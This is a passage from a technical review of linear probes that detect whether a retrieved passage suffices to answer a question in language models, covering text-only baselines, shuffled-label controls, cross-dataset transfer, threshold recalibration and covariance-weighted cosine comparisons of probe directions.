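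A sufficiency probe gives one label to a whole prompt, so the control must assign random labels to something other than words. One option is to give each passage a random label, then train the probe on some of each passage's questions and test it on the others. A high score would mean that the probe can recognise individual passages, which is harmless if each passage appears equally often with both real labels.

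*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that is easier to adapt. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written reasoning chain will recover the right answer when patched into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. The real probes beat the shuffled-label controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

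One could shuffle the sufficiency labels among passages of similar length. If a probe gets an AUROC of 0.93 with the real labels and 0.80 with the shuffled labels, length accounts for much of its score, and something else must explain the remaining 0.13. The same procedure works for any suspected cue that is measurable, such as the source dataset or question type.

### Classifiers that see only the words

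Text-only classifiers can find cues that nobody thought to list. The usual one uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a prompt and gives rare words more weight than common ones. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which concerns probes for unsafe requests, compares four versions: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. The character sequences worked best, so a researcher who had tried only single words would have underestimated how well a text-only classifier can do.

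For sufficiency, it helps to fit separate baseline classifiers to the question, the passage, both together, their lengths, and the number of words they share. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest such baseline, and reports that margin with its results.

A probe may outperform a word-based classifier by only a small margin. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering or overly agreeable responses in Gemma-3-12B beat a TF-IDF classifier by only 0.01–0.03 AUROC. The TF-IDF classifier alone reached 0.97 on factual questions. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), hidden states improved the detection of different reasoning operations by 0.041–0.097.

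A probe that beats word counts by a large margin may still rely on surface cues, and a small margin doesn't prove that it relies on the same words. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so they contain no information about the label that the prompt lacks, but they put that information in a form that a weighted sum can use. A probe may beat word counts because the model has computed whether the passage answers the question, or because it has encoded a shortcut that word counts miss, such as whether the passage contains any date when the question asks for one.

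A test set with misleading wording gives stronger evidence. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the abilities a request would require, and tested the probes on 220 requests whose wording suggested the wrong abilities. The probes were right 79% of the time on the ability in question, compared with about 62% for three text classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings. A similar test for sufficiency would include passages that repeat the question's words without answering it, and passages that answer it in different words.

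The design of the examples can also rule out any shortcut that adds one number for the question to another for the passage, such as a weighted sum of their word counts. Suppose there are two questions and two passages, where the first passage answers only the first question and the second answers only the second. The two matching pairs are sufficient and the two crossed pairs are insufficient. If the questions contribute 3 and 1 and the passages contribute 2 and 0, the matching pairs score 5 and 1, and the crossed pairs both score 3. One matching pair scores above both crossed pairs and the other scores below both, so the AUROC is 0.5. Any score of this kind has an AUROC of 0.5 within such a block of four, because the matching and crossed pairs have the same total.

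A probe that succeeds within these blocks must be using something about how the question and the passage relate, but that could still be the number of words they share. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) explains that shared words are a poor substitute for sufficiency because checking that keywords are present is different from judging whether the facts support an inference.

Another check is to restrict what the language model reads. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses pairs of prompts to test whether a probe can detect how evidence bears on a causal question. The probe recovered 21 of 49 pairs in Qwen2.5-7B when the model read the full prompt, and none when the prompt omitted the evidence or contained only the evidence. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, apply the same idea to detectors of unsupported answers. They give the model the answer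 alone, then add the question, then add the retrieved text. If a detector does equally well without the retrieved text, it cannot be checking the answer against that text.

### One question with four contexts

Uyar, in *Binary Context Sufficiency in Hidden States*, combined many of these controls in one experiment. The questions come from HotpotQA and need facts from two paragraphs. For example, one paragraph might name a film's director and another give the director's birthplace. Uyar made four contexts for each question, each with four paragraphs:

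- both supporting paragraphs with easy distractors (sufficient)
- both supporting paragraphs with harder distractors (sufficient)
- one supporting paragraph, with a distractor in place of the other (missing evidence)
- one supporting paragraph, with a similar but unhelpful paragraph in place of the other (misleading evidence).

All four versions share the same question, so its wording and difficulty cannot predict the label. Uyar put all versions of a question in the same split, dividing the 2,006 questions into 1,242 for training, 376 for validation and 388 for testing. To limit the role of memory, the main results include only questions that Qwen2.5-7B failed to answer without context.

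The prompt asked the model to write two short reasoning steps. Uyar fitted logistic probes at the end of the prompt and after each step, and used the validation questions to choose the layer. The table shows how well each signal separated sufficient from insufficient contexts, first on all test examples that passed the memory check, then separately on those the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

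| Signal | All | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency probe, end of prompt | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| Sufficiency probe, after two steps | 0.952 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Word features of the context (TF-IDF) | 0.815 | | |
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.809 | 0.768 | 0.769 |
| Asking the model if the context suffices | 0.735 | | |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.592 | | |
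| Question alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The probe beat the word features by 0.137 when read after two steps. To test whether page titles revealed the label, Uyar removed them and repeated the experiment. The probe fell to 0.936 and the word features to 0.762, which widened the gap to 0.174. Titles are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's advantage.

The reasoning steps did not improve the probe's score. The end-of-prompt probe scored slightly higher than the later one, though the difference could be due to chance. The model had apparently processed the relevant information by the time it finished reading the prompt, which supports the usual choice of probing at the last prompt token.

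Uyar trained another probe to distinguish contexts with sufficient, missing or misleading evidence, but it barely separated the last two. After two steps, its AUROC for missing versus misleading evidence was 0.505, with a confidence interval that included 0.5. At the end of the prompt it was 0.576, about the same as the 0.580 from the word features. This doesn't matter for a sufficiency score, since neither kind of context is enough to answer the question. But a system that had to choose between searching for a missing fact and discarding a misleading paragraph could not rely on this probe.

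When Uyar repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe did no better than the word features. After two steps, the probe reached 0.803 and the word features reached 0.806. The model had not followed the original prompt's format on any of the first seven questions, so Uyar changed how its reasoning began and where to read the steps. The model also answered only three of the relevant test examples correctly, too few to check the signal separately for correct answers. The strong result therefore comes from one model and one family of questions.

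Another weakness is that Uyar required every insufficient context to omit the reference answer from both its paragraphs and its titles. This avoids accidentally sufficient contexts, but it also excludes contexts that contain an answer without supporting it, like the decoys in SQuAD 2.0. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the context contains a plausible candidate at the end of the chain, even if it could not tell whether the text supports that candidate. Adding insufficient contexts that mention the correct answer for an unrelated reason would test this.

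### Sufficiency or expected correctness

Models answer correctly more often when the context suffices, so a probe trained on sufficiency may instead predict correctness. To check this, Uyar split the results by whether the answer was correct. Uyar argues that a probe that only predicted correctness should fail to distinguish sufficient from insufficient contexts within each group, because every answer in the group has the same outcome. In the test set, 87 answers were correct despite an insufficient context, and 368 were wrong despite a sufficient one.

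That argument is too strong, because comparing only answers with the same outcome does not control for how likely the model was to answer correctly. Suppose the model answers correctly half the time from sufficient contexts and a tenth of the time from insufficient ones. A score equal to this expected success rate would be 0.5 for every sufficient context and 0.1 for every insufficient one. It would separate the two perfectly even among correct answers, because an insufficient context would still score 0.1 when the model guessed correctly.

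Uyar's results confirm this, since the probe trained on correctness still separated sufficient from insufficient contexts within both groups, with AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.769. The sufficiency probe's much higher AUROCs, 0.979 and 0.939, are better evidence. Sufficiency labels evidently carry information that correctness labels do not, though the two directions may still overlap.

A model's activations can predict whether it will answer correctly even when it has no context. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a model's mean activations on trivia questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. They read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction also predicted success on questions about cities, notable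 people and Olympic medals, but not on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

For comparison, they trained classifiers on question embeddings from a separate model. Logistic regression on these embeddings did slightly better than the direction on the original trivia questions, but worse on the other factual sets. On questions about notable people, the direction beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 AUROC points. A probe that loses to a text classifier on the training dataset may therefore still rely on different cues and behave differently on new data.

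A sufficiency probe also reads a position at the end of the prompt, so it could pick up some of this expectation. Contexts that are sufficient but false can test whether it does. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) built such contexts by replacing every mention of the correct answer with a wrong one. Llama-3-8B answered 71% of their trivia questions correctly with no context, 89% with the original context, 36% with the altered one and 58% with an unrelated one.

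A sufficiency probe should score the altered contexts as high as the originals and the unrelated ones low. A correctness probe should score the altered contexts lowest, if it can predict that the model will repeat the false answer. Liu and colleagues used these contexts to test other internal measures. Their correctness classifiers, which read the first answer token without any context, were about 75% accurate. For Llama-3-8B, the version using hidden states reached 75.9%, compared with 69.9% for always guessing "correct".

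### When the question gives the label away

A text-only control can change how a high score should be interpreted. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) probed five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, which mixes questions that nobody can answer with ordinary factual ones. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.97–0.99, but a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Philosophical questions use different vocabulary from factual ones, so a classifier can often predict the label without any judgement about what is knowable.

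Wagner then used CREPE, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. Questions with and without a false assumption come from the same forum users, so their wording should differ less.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Logistic probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means | | 0.74–0.78 |
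| Classifier on the model's answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |

With most of the vocabulary cue gone, the probes scored far lower, though still above the text classifier. Removing the cue may not explain the whole drop, because false assumptions may also be harder to detect than unanswerable questions. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE, which suggests the datasets share a moderate signal.

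Neither dataset includes passages, so these results are not about context sufficiency, but they include a control that sufficiency researchers could use. Wagner trained a probe on correctly answered questions and unanswerable ones, leaving out all answerable questions that the model got wrong. Correctness predicted the training labels perfectly, so the probe could have learned correctness. Yet it scored the omitted questions much like the correctly answered ones. It separated the omitted questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98, and from the correctly answered ones with only 0.60–0.70.

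Wagner concludes that the model's representation groups answerable questions together, whether or not the model answers them correctly. The vocabulary cue offers a simpler explanation for part of this, because a wrongly answered factual question still contains the words of a factual question, and a probe that detected those words would group it with the others. The control would be more convincing on matched contexts. One could train a probe on sufficient contexts that led to correct answers and insufficient ones that led to wrong answers, then check whether it gives high scores to sufficient contexts that led to wrong answers.

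### Unsupported text and repeated text

Probes for a related property have been tested without the easy cues. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a model a source text followed by a finished sentence. They trained a logistic probe on the activation at the final full stop to detect whether the source supported the sentence. This differs from detecting context sufficiency because the claim to check is already written.

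On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, the probe reached an F1 of 0.99. Another language model had created the unsupported sentences by adding an invented detail to each summary, so they tended to contain new names or facts. O'Neill and colleagues also built ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first. In one, a bald character goes for a haircut. Such a contradiction need not introduce new details, and the reader has to combine two facts to see it.

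The F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.75 on ContraTales because logical contradictions were harder to detect with a weighted sum of the activations. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a new probe to the stories, so the fall was not a failure to transfer. A measure of word overlap scored 0.66, no better than calling every ending a contradiction if half of them are. Model size helped, and the probe reached 0.84 on Gemma-2-27B, the largest model they tested. A sufficiency probe could have the same weakness, working well when a name is missing and less well when the passage has all the right names but does not support the inference.

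O'Neill and colleagues also ran a probe over a million passages of ordinary text and read those with the most extreme scores. The passages that scored as most strongly supported were full of repeated phrases, quoted messages and formulaic technical or religious language. Those at the other extreme had no clear pattern. Adding the direction to Gemma-2-2B as it wrote summaries showed a similar trade-off between unsupported claims and repetition. With one sign, 86% of the summaries included unsupported claims and the model rarely repeated itself, while reversing the sign lowered unsupported claims to 35% but led to repetition in 84% of the summaries.

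A direction that tracked only support would have no obvious reason to control repetition. This one may partly encode whether text is new or copied, which would work well on news summaries because copied text is always supported. Reading the highest- and lowest-scoring passages in unrelated data is an easy check for sufficiency probes too. If the highest-scoring passages were long lists of names, for example, it would be worth testing whether the probe responds to names.

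### What the passage hides about memory

A model may answer from memory even when the passage contains the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens by changing a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, while one that gave the original value had answered from memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers with a clear outcome came from memory.

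In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the body of each passage but not its title, so a model could read "2016" in the title and appear to remember it. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to predict the source of each answer from the model's output probabilities. Measurements with the passages in the prompt were uninformative in five of the six models, with confidence intervals that included an AUROC of 0.5. The sixth model had only six answers from memory. Measurements without the passages did better. For example, the model's uncertainty about the disputed value gave AUROCs of 0.61–0.83. They explain that once a passage supports a remembered fact, the model is confident whether it answers from memory or from the passage, so its probabilities don't distinguish the two sources.

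Even the better signal mostly detected what the model could recall rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. Among those 220, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Abbas and colleagues did not test hidden states, which could contain information about an answer's source that the output probabilities lack.

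The model's confidence with the passage present is therefore a poor way to check whether it remembers the answer. Testing a sufficiency probe requires a separate run without the passage, as in Uyar's experiment. Discarding every question the model can answer unaided removes the problem from the test set, but doesn't show how the probe behaves on such questions in use. Comparing the probe's scores on insufficient contexts, with those questions included, would show this. If the probe tracks the context, its scores should be equally low whether or not the model remembers the answer. Higher scores for remembered answers would mean that the probe is partly measuring whether the model can answer at all.

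## Testing the direction on other datasets and other kinds of missing information

A probe fitted on one dataset can fail on another in two ways. Its scores may all shift up or down, so the old threshold is wrong even though sufficient contexts still score higher than insufficient ones. Or the probe may no longer rank sufficient contexts above insufficient ones. Recalibration fixes only the first problem, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

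Three measurements on the new dataset distinguish a poor threshold from a poor direction: the probe's performance with its old threshold, its performance with a new threshold, and the performance of a probe trained on the new dataset. The difference between the first two is the loss due to the threshold, and the difference between the last two is the loss due to the direction.

### Between passage datasets

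Lavi and colleagues scored each of their four difference-of-means directions on the other three datasets, first with the original threshold and then with one reset using the new dataset's validation examples. The table gives the average F1 over the two classes, with overall averages calculated from their results.

| Direction from | Tested on | Model | Old threshold | New threshold | Test set's own direction |
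|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Llama | 48.6 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Llama | 51.0 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| Natural Questions | RepLiQA | Gemma | 78.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Gemma | 67.2 | 72.5 | 84.2 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | Llama | 69.0 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | Gemma | 72.6 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

Llama's SQuAD direction works as well on MuSiQue as MuSiQue's own direction, but only with a new threshold, which gets about 77% of each class right. With its original threshold, it rejected 97.9% of the insufficient contexts but accepted only 16.4% of the sufficient ones. The MuSiQue direction had the opposite problem on SQuAD, where it accepted 99.6% of the sufficient contexts but rejected only 18.5% of the insufficient ones, and a new threshold fixed that too. Both errors make sense if MuSiQue's contexts, which combine several paragraphs,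 score lower than SQuAD's whether or not they suffice.

For the two Gemma pairs in the table, however, a new threshold recovered only a few points, and the directions still scored 8 and 12 points lower than the test sets' own directions. Across all pairs, the threshold accounts for about 13 of the 15 points that Llama lost and 7 of the 10 that Gemma lost.

The transfer from SQuAD to RepLiQA is also better evidence than RepLiQA's own scores. A question's wording is nearly enough to predict its label in RepLiQA but barely helps in SQuAD, so a direction fitted on SQuAD is unlikely to reflect that cue. On RepLiQA, it still reached an F1 of 91.5 for Llama and 89.9 for Gemma with new thresholds.

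If the threshold is reset on labelled examples, the test uses labels from the new dataset. Sometimes a rough estimate of the proportion of sufficient contexts is enough to set the threshold without labels. Half of the MuSiQue examples are insufficient, but the SQuAD direction with its old threshold classified 91% of all the examples as insufficient. A threshold at the median score would have classified exactly half as insufficient, and the threshold chosen with labels classified almost exactly half that way. This method fails if the direction ranks the examples poorly or the estimated proportion is wrong.

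The paper gives conflicting F1 scores for Llama's Natural Questions direction on MuSiQue after recalibration. The heat map shows 77.1, while an appendix table implies about 58. The threshold for the lower figure accepts 29% of the sufficient contexts and rejects 96% of the insufficient ones, which puts it no closer to the ideal corner of the ROC plot than a coin flip. Lavi and colleagues' selection rule should not have produced this threshold, so the heat map is probably right, and the averages above use its figure.

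### Did the difference of means transfer better?

Lavi and colleagues emphasise recall, the share of insufficient examples that a probe rejects. On unseen datasets, recall fell by an average of 30.2 points for the logistic probe and 7.4 points for the difference of means. But a probe can also have high recall because it rejects too many contexts. In Llama, the directions computed from the other three datasets rejected 96–98% of MuSiQue's insufficient contexts, more than MuSiQue's own direction did, and they also rejected most of its sufficient contexts.

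The gap is smaller in F1, which counts both false positives and false negatives. With the original thresholds, the logistic probe averaged an F1 of 65.9 on unseen datasets for Llama and 68.6 for Gemma, about 3 to 4 points below the difference of means. The logistic probe did better only on MuSiQue, by 8.4 to 12.2 points.

After recalibration, the difference of means was significantly more accurate than the logistic probe in 11 of 12 pairs on Llama and 10 of 12 on Gemma. But Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold only for the difference of means, so this isn't a fair comparison of directions. With the original thresholds, the difference of means was significantly more accurate in 7 of 12 pairs on each model. Some of the logistic probe's errors also seem to be threshold errors. On Llama, for example, the probe fitted to MuSiQue rejected only 11.4% of SQuAD's insufficient contexts. The difference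 of means did transfer better without recalibration, as one would expect if logistic regression had relied on correlations specific to its training set. But these results don't show that the difference of means ranks unseen examples better.

The passage directions also did fairly well on SelfAware, which has no passages and whose unanswerable questions have no known answer. Recalibration raised the F1 from 46.0–56.7 to 71.3–78.7, depending on the training dataset. On CREPE, where some questions rest on a false assumption, it raised the F1 from 35.6–46.0 to 59.1–61.9. If these scores are averages over both classes, as in the main results, guessing would score about 50, so the CREPE result is weak.

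One explanation for the SelfAware result is that the model represents a missing passage and a missing answer in a similar way. Another is that the direction partly reflects whether the model is about to abstain, since Lavi and colleagues chose it for how strongly it made the model reply "unanswerable". A model may abstain for many reasons, and a direction tied to abstention could transfer between them without tracking whether the context is sufficient.

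### Less stable results outside SQuAD

Heindrich and colleagues got much less consistent transfer. They fitted linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD examples at two layers of Gemma 2, and tested them on four other sets:

- IDK, which has short passages and questions such as where an arrest took place
- BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers
- Equation, which gives the values of some variables and asks for an expression that may include another variable
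- Celebrity, which mentions a famous actor or an invented person and asks for that person's age.

Heindrich and colleagues also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of a large dictionary (131,000 features here). Interpretability researchers hope that each such feature matches a single concept. If so, an answerability feature might transfer better than a fitted probe. The team picked the features that best predicted the SQuAD labels, then fitted only a slope and an intercept for each.

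At layer 31, the linear probes were about 90% accurate on SQuAD and the best features about 80%. Results on the other datasets varied. The probe and several features did well on Equation, and a few features matched the probe on IDK, while the features did badly on BoolQ and the probe did badly on Celebrity. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but not the same features they had selected on SQuAD. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

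They then refitted the linear probe on ten random samples of training data. Its accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot, even though the ten directions pointed almost the same way (high cosine similarity). A misplaced threshold could explain this. Suppose the average activation on a new dataset lies 10 units away from SQuAD's, at right angles to the probe's direction. Turning the direction by 6° towards the new dataset leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original, but raises every score on that dataset by about 1, which can push many of them past the threshold.

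One likely reason the two studies disagree is that Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy with the intercept from training, so their results don't separate errors caused by bad rankings from errors caused by misplaced thresholds. Lavi and colleagues' results at the old thresholds were also erratic.

The choice of datasets also matters. In a typical Celebrity example, the text says that someone saw an article about Gerard Butler, who is a great actor, and the question is how old he is. The dataset labels this answerable because the model may have memorized his age, but the text doesn't contain it. The contexts for real and invented names are therefore both insufficient, and a sufficiency probe should not separate them.

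The studies also used different prompts. Lavi and colleagues told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not contain enough information, while Heindrich and colleagues' default prompt only asked for an answer. If the first prompt makes the model prepare to abstain, every dataset may share that signal. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

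Related probes also transfer unevenly. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes for unsupported text kept AUROCs of 0.84–0.94 on question answering in a new dataset, but only 0.64–0.70 on summaries in the same dataset, although the training data had included summaries.

### Information missing from the question, the passage or the world

Kamiński and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between three reasons a question can be unanswerable, using two datasets for each: a mathematics problem lacks necessary information (SUM and UMWP); a passage lacks the information needed to answer the question (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue); or nobody knows the answer (SelfAware and KUQ). Each dataset had about 600 examples, half of them answerable. They trained logistic probes on activations at the last prompt token and applied them to the new datasets without refitting.

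The direction transferred between the two mathematics sets with an AUROC of 0.77–0.97 across the six models, and between the two passage sets with an AUROC of 0.77–0.90. The two problems in each mathematics pair differ by small edits, and the two items in each MuSiQue pair share a question and have similar paragraphs. A classifier that used only words failed on SUM and MuSiQue, with AUROCs of 0.24 and 0.48, so word counts don't explain the transfer.

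If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 70–82% at the best threshold, which is useful but far from perfect. In Lavi and colleagues' study, logistic probes trained on SQuAD had F1 scores of only 53.8 and 61.1 on MuSiQue. Kamiński and colleagues' probes, also trained on SQuAD, ranked MuSiQue examples with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90. This suggests that the threshold caused much of the low F1 in Lavi and colleagues' study, though the comparison is indirect because the models differed.

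| Model | SQuAD to MuSiQue | MuSiQue to SQuAD | SelfAware to SUM | SelfAware to SUM, word cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Questions that nobody can answer may be a separate case. Probes trained on SelfAware had AUROCs of about 0.995 on held-out SelfAware questions but were close to guessing on SUM. However, SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions use different vocabulary, and a probe that learned the vocabulary would also fail on SUM's math problems. Testing on KUQ can't rule this out because KUQ has the same flaw. A word classifier trained on either SelfAware or KUQ reached 0.89–0.91 on the other.

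Kamiński and colleagues therefore predicted each activation from the words in the prompt and subtracted the prediction. The residuals still separated SelfAware's classes, with AUROCs of 0.81–0.92. They transferred to SUM much better in three of the six models, but transfer stayed poor in the other three. In the models that improved, vocabulary had been obscuring a signal shared by the two datasets.

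Transfer scores also depended on the choice of layer. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used the layer where probes did best on average on the datasets they were trained on. When the layer was chosen using the first four datasets (all but MuSiQue and KUQ), scores for transfer between mathematics and SQuAD ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the chosen layer in three models, for instance from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. The range for mathematics and SQuAD then widened to 0.38 to 0.94, though the examples in those two datasets were the same. Scores for transfer between mathematics and MuSiQue ranged from 0.17 to 0.90.

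Before running the first tests, they decided to call the signals separate if transfer averaged 0.65 or less, or dropped at least 0.20 from the score on the training dataset. Four of the six models met this criterion, two of them only narrowly. All six met it when they picked each layer using the training dataset alone.

Training on several datasets together gave better results. A probe trained on mathematics problems and SelfAware questions, without passages, reached an AUROC of 0.87–0.94 on SQuAD in at least five of the models. These figures are upper limits because Kamiński and colleagues chose the layer by its score on SQuAD. They conclude that probes transfer robustly between datasets that lack the same kind of information, but leave open whether models represent the different kinds separately.

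### Why angles depend on the coordinates

Another way to compare datasets is to measure the angle between their directions. Suppose the difference of means is (3, 1) for mathematics problems and (3, −1) for passages. Their cosine is

(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

which is an angle of 37°, so the directions look similar. Now suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Dividing each coordinate by its spread turns the two directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. They are at right angles.

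Both calculations are correct. The first measures distances in the model's own units, where the large first coordinate dominates, while the second measures them relative to how much each coordinate usually varies. Whitening generalizes this rescaling and also removes correlations between coordinates.

Kamiński and colleagues' results changed in this way. In the original coordinates, the direction for questions nobody can answer was 5° to 16° further from the mathematics and passage directions than those two were from each other, in all six models. After whitening, this gap was not significantly positive in any model and was significantly negative in three. In both Gemma models, replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue also reversed the gap in the original coordinates. Small angles are also hard to interpret because directions computed from two halves of the same dataset differed by 14° to 29°.

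Du and Hu found a similar dependence when they compared a direction for mathematically or logically impossible prompts with one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.240 in the full residual stream. It fell to 0.097 after they removed the 100 main directions along which answerable prompts vary, so much of the apparent similarity came from variation in properties such as topic and format.

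Probe weights change in the opposite way from differences of means, so dividing the coordinates by 3 and 1 multiplies the weights by 3 and 1. Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. In general, for weights u and v and test data with covariance Σ, the rescaled cosine is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data depends on how much each coordinate varies, as well as on the probes' weights. Two probes can therefore have perpendicular weights and still rank most examples alike, if the coordinate on which their weights agree varies much more than the others.

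*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows that the covariance-weighted cosine between a probe and one trained on the test dataset predicts how well the first probe transfers. In experiments on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, this cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

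The AUROC and the weighted cosine rise together because both depend on s, the distance between the class averages along the probe's direction divided by the spread within each class. For Gaussian classes, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the classes are equally common and the test set's best linear probe separates them very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). At s = 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the cosine is 0. At s = 1 they are 0.76 and 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Plotted against each other, these three pairs lie almost on a straight line.

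The result is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because fitting the comparison probe requires labels from the new dataset, and with those labels you can measure the AUROC directly. It also works less well when the comparison probe is a difference of means.

### What "the same direction" can mean

Two probes may fail on each other's datasets even when one direction would work on both. Suppose the difference of means is (1, 2) on one dataset and (1, −2) on another, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Each difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of 0.94 on its own dataset and 0.17 on the other, but the direction (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.76 on both. Testing each probe on the other dataset would not reveal this direction, but averaging the two differences would.

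Truthfulness probes show a similar pattern. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on factual and other ordinary truths were near chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of truthfulness together did well on each. After removing four shared directions from the activations, the researchers could still find directions that worked on one kind and were near chance on the others. The activations therefore contained both general and specific directions, and a probe trained on one dataset can mix the two.

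In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) found that training on several sources also helped probes that predict wrong answers. The AUROC of their single-source probes fell from 0.759 to 0.709 on new question-answering datasets. With several sources, keeping only 250 of the 2,560 coordinates raised the AUROC from 0.763 to 0.807. Random sets of 250 coordinates reached 0.788, so most of the gain came from limiting what the probe could fit.

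A claim that two datasets share a direction could therefore mean that their directions are nearly parallel in some stated coordinates, that two probes rank the same examples alike, or that a single direction separates the classes in both datasets. Good transfer between SQuAD and MuSiQue directly supports the third meaning, since one probe ranks examples well in both. Neither this result nor poor transfer between mathematics and passages establishes whether the model has one variable for sufficiency or two.

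### Distance from answerable prompts

*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, May 2026) uses a different method, which needs no unanswerable examples for fitting. Du averaged the activations of answerable prompts and scored each prompt by its distance from that average, or centroid. The prompts were short questions without passages, and each answerable question was paired with a similar unanswerable one, such as the next prime after 29 and the next prime after the largest prime. Du tested Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

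| Type of question | Pairs | AUROC | p-values in the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | below 0.0001 in all |
| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.36–0.57 |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.008, 0.11 and 0.16 |

The impossible mathematics questions were clearly further from the centroid, but the factual questions, such as what the currency of Atlantis is, were not. Du argues that an impossible operation disrupts the form of a mathematics question, while a question about Atlantis looks like any other factual question.

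Ten pairs are too few to support that contrast. With ten examples per class, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the test could easily miss a moderate signal. Du replies that ten pairs were enough to detect the effect in mathematics, but that only rules out an effect of similar size for facts, not a smaller one.

The AUROCs are also too high, because Du scored the same answerable prompts used to compute the centroid. Each of these prompts pulled the centroid towards itself, while the unanswerable prompts had no effect on it. The pull is strongest when there are only ten answerable prompts. The p-values don't have this problem, because Du recomputed the centroid each time the labels were shuffled. They are the better evidence, and they support a signal in mathematics for all three models but in code only for Qwen.

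Even the mathematics result may not reflect answerability. The gap between answerable and impossible questions peaked between layers 2 and 5, and Du acknowledges that the impossible ones may just be unusual strings of words. The method measures how far a prompt is from typical answerable ones in any respect, so an odd but answerable question would also be far from them.

In their later study, Du and Hu used labels from both classes and got a mean AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models on impossible math and coding problems. They don't extend that result to passages that lack an answer.

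### When the information arrives over several turns

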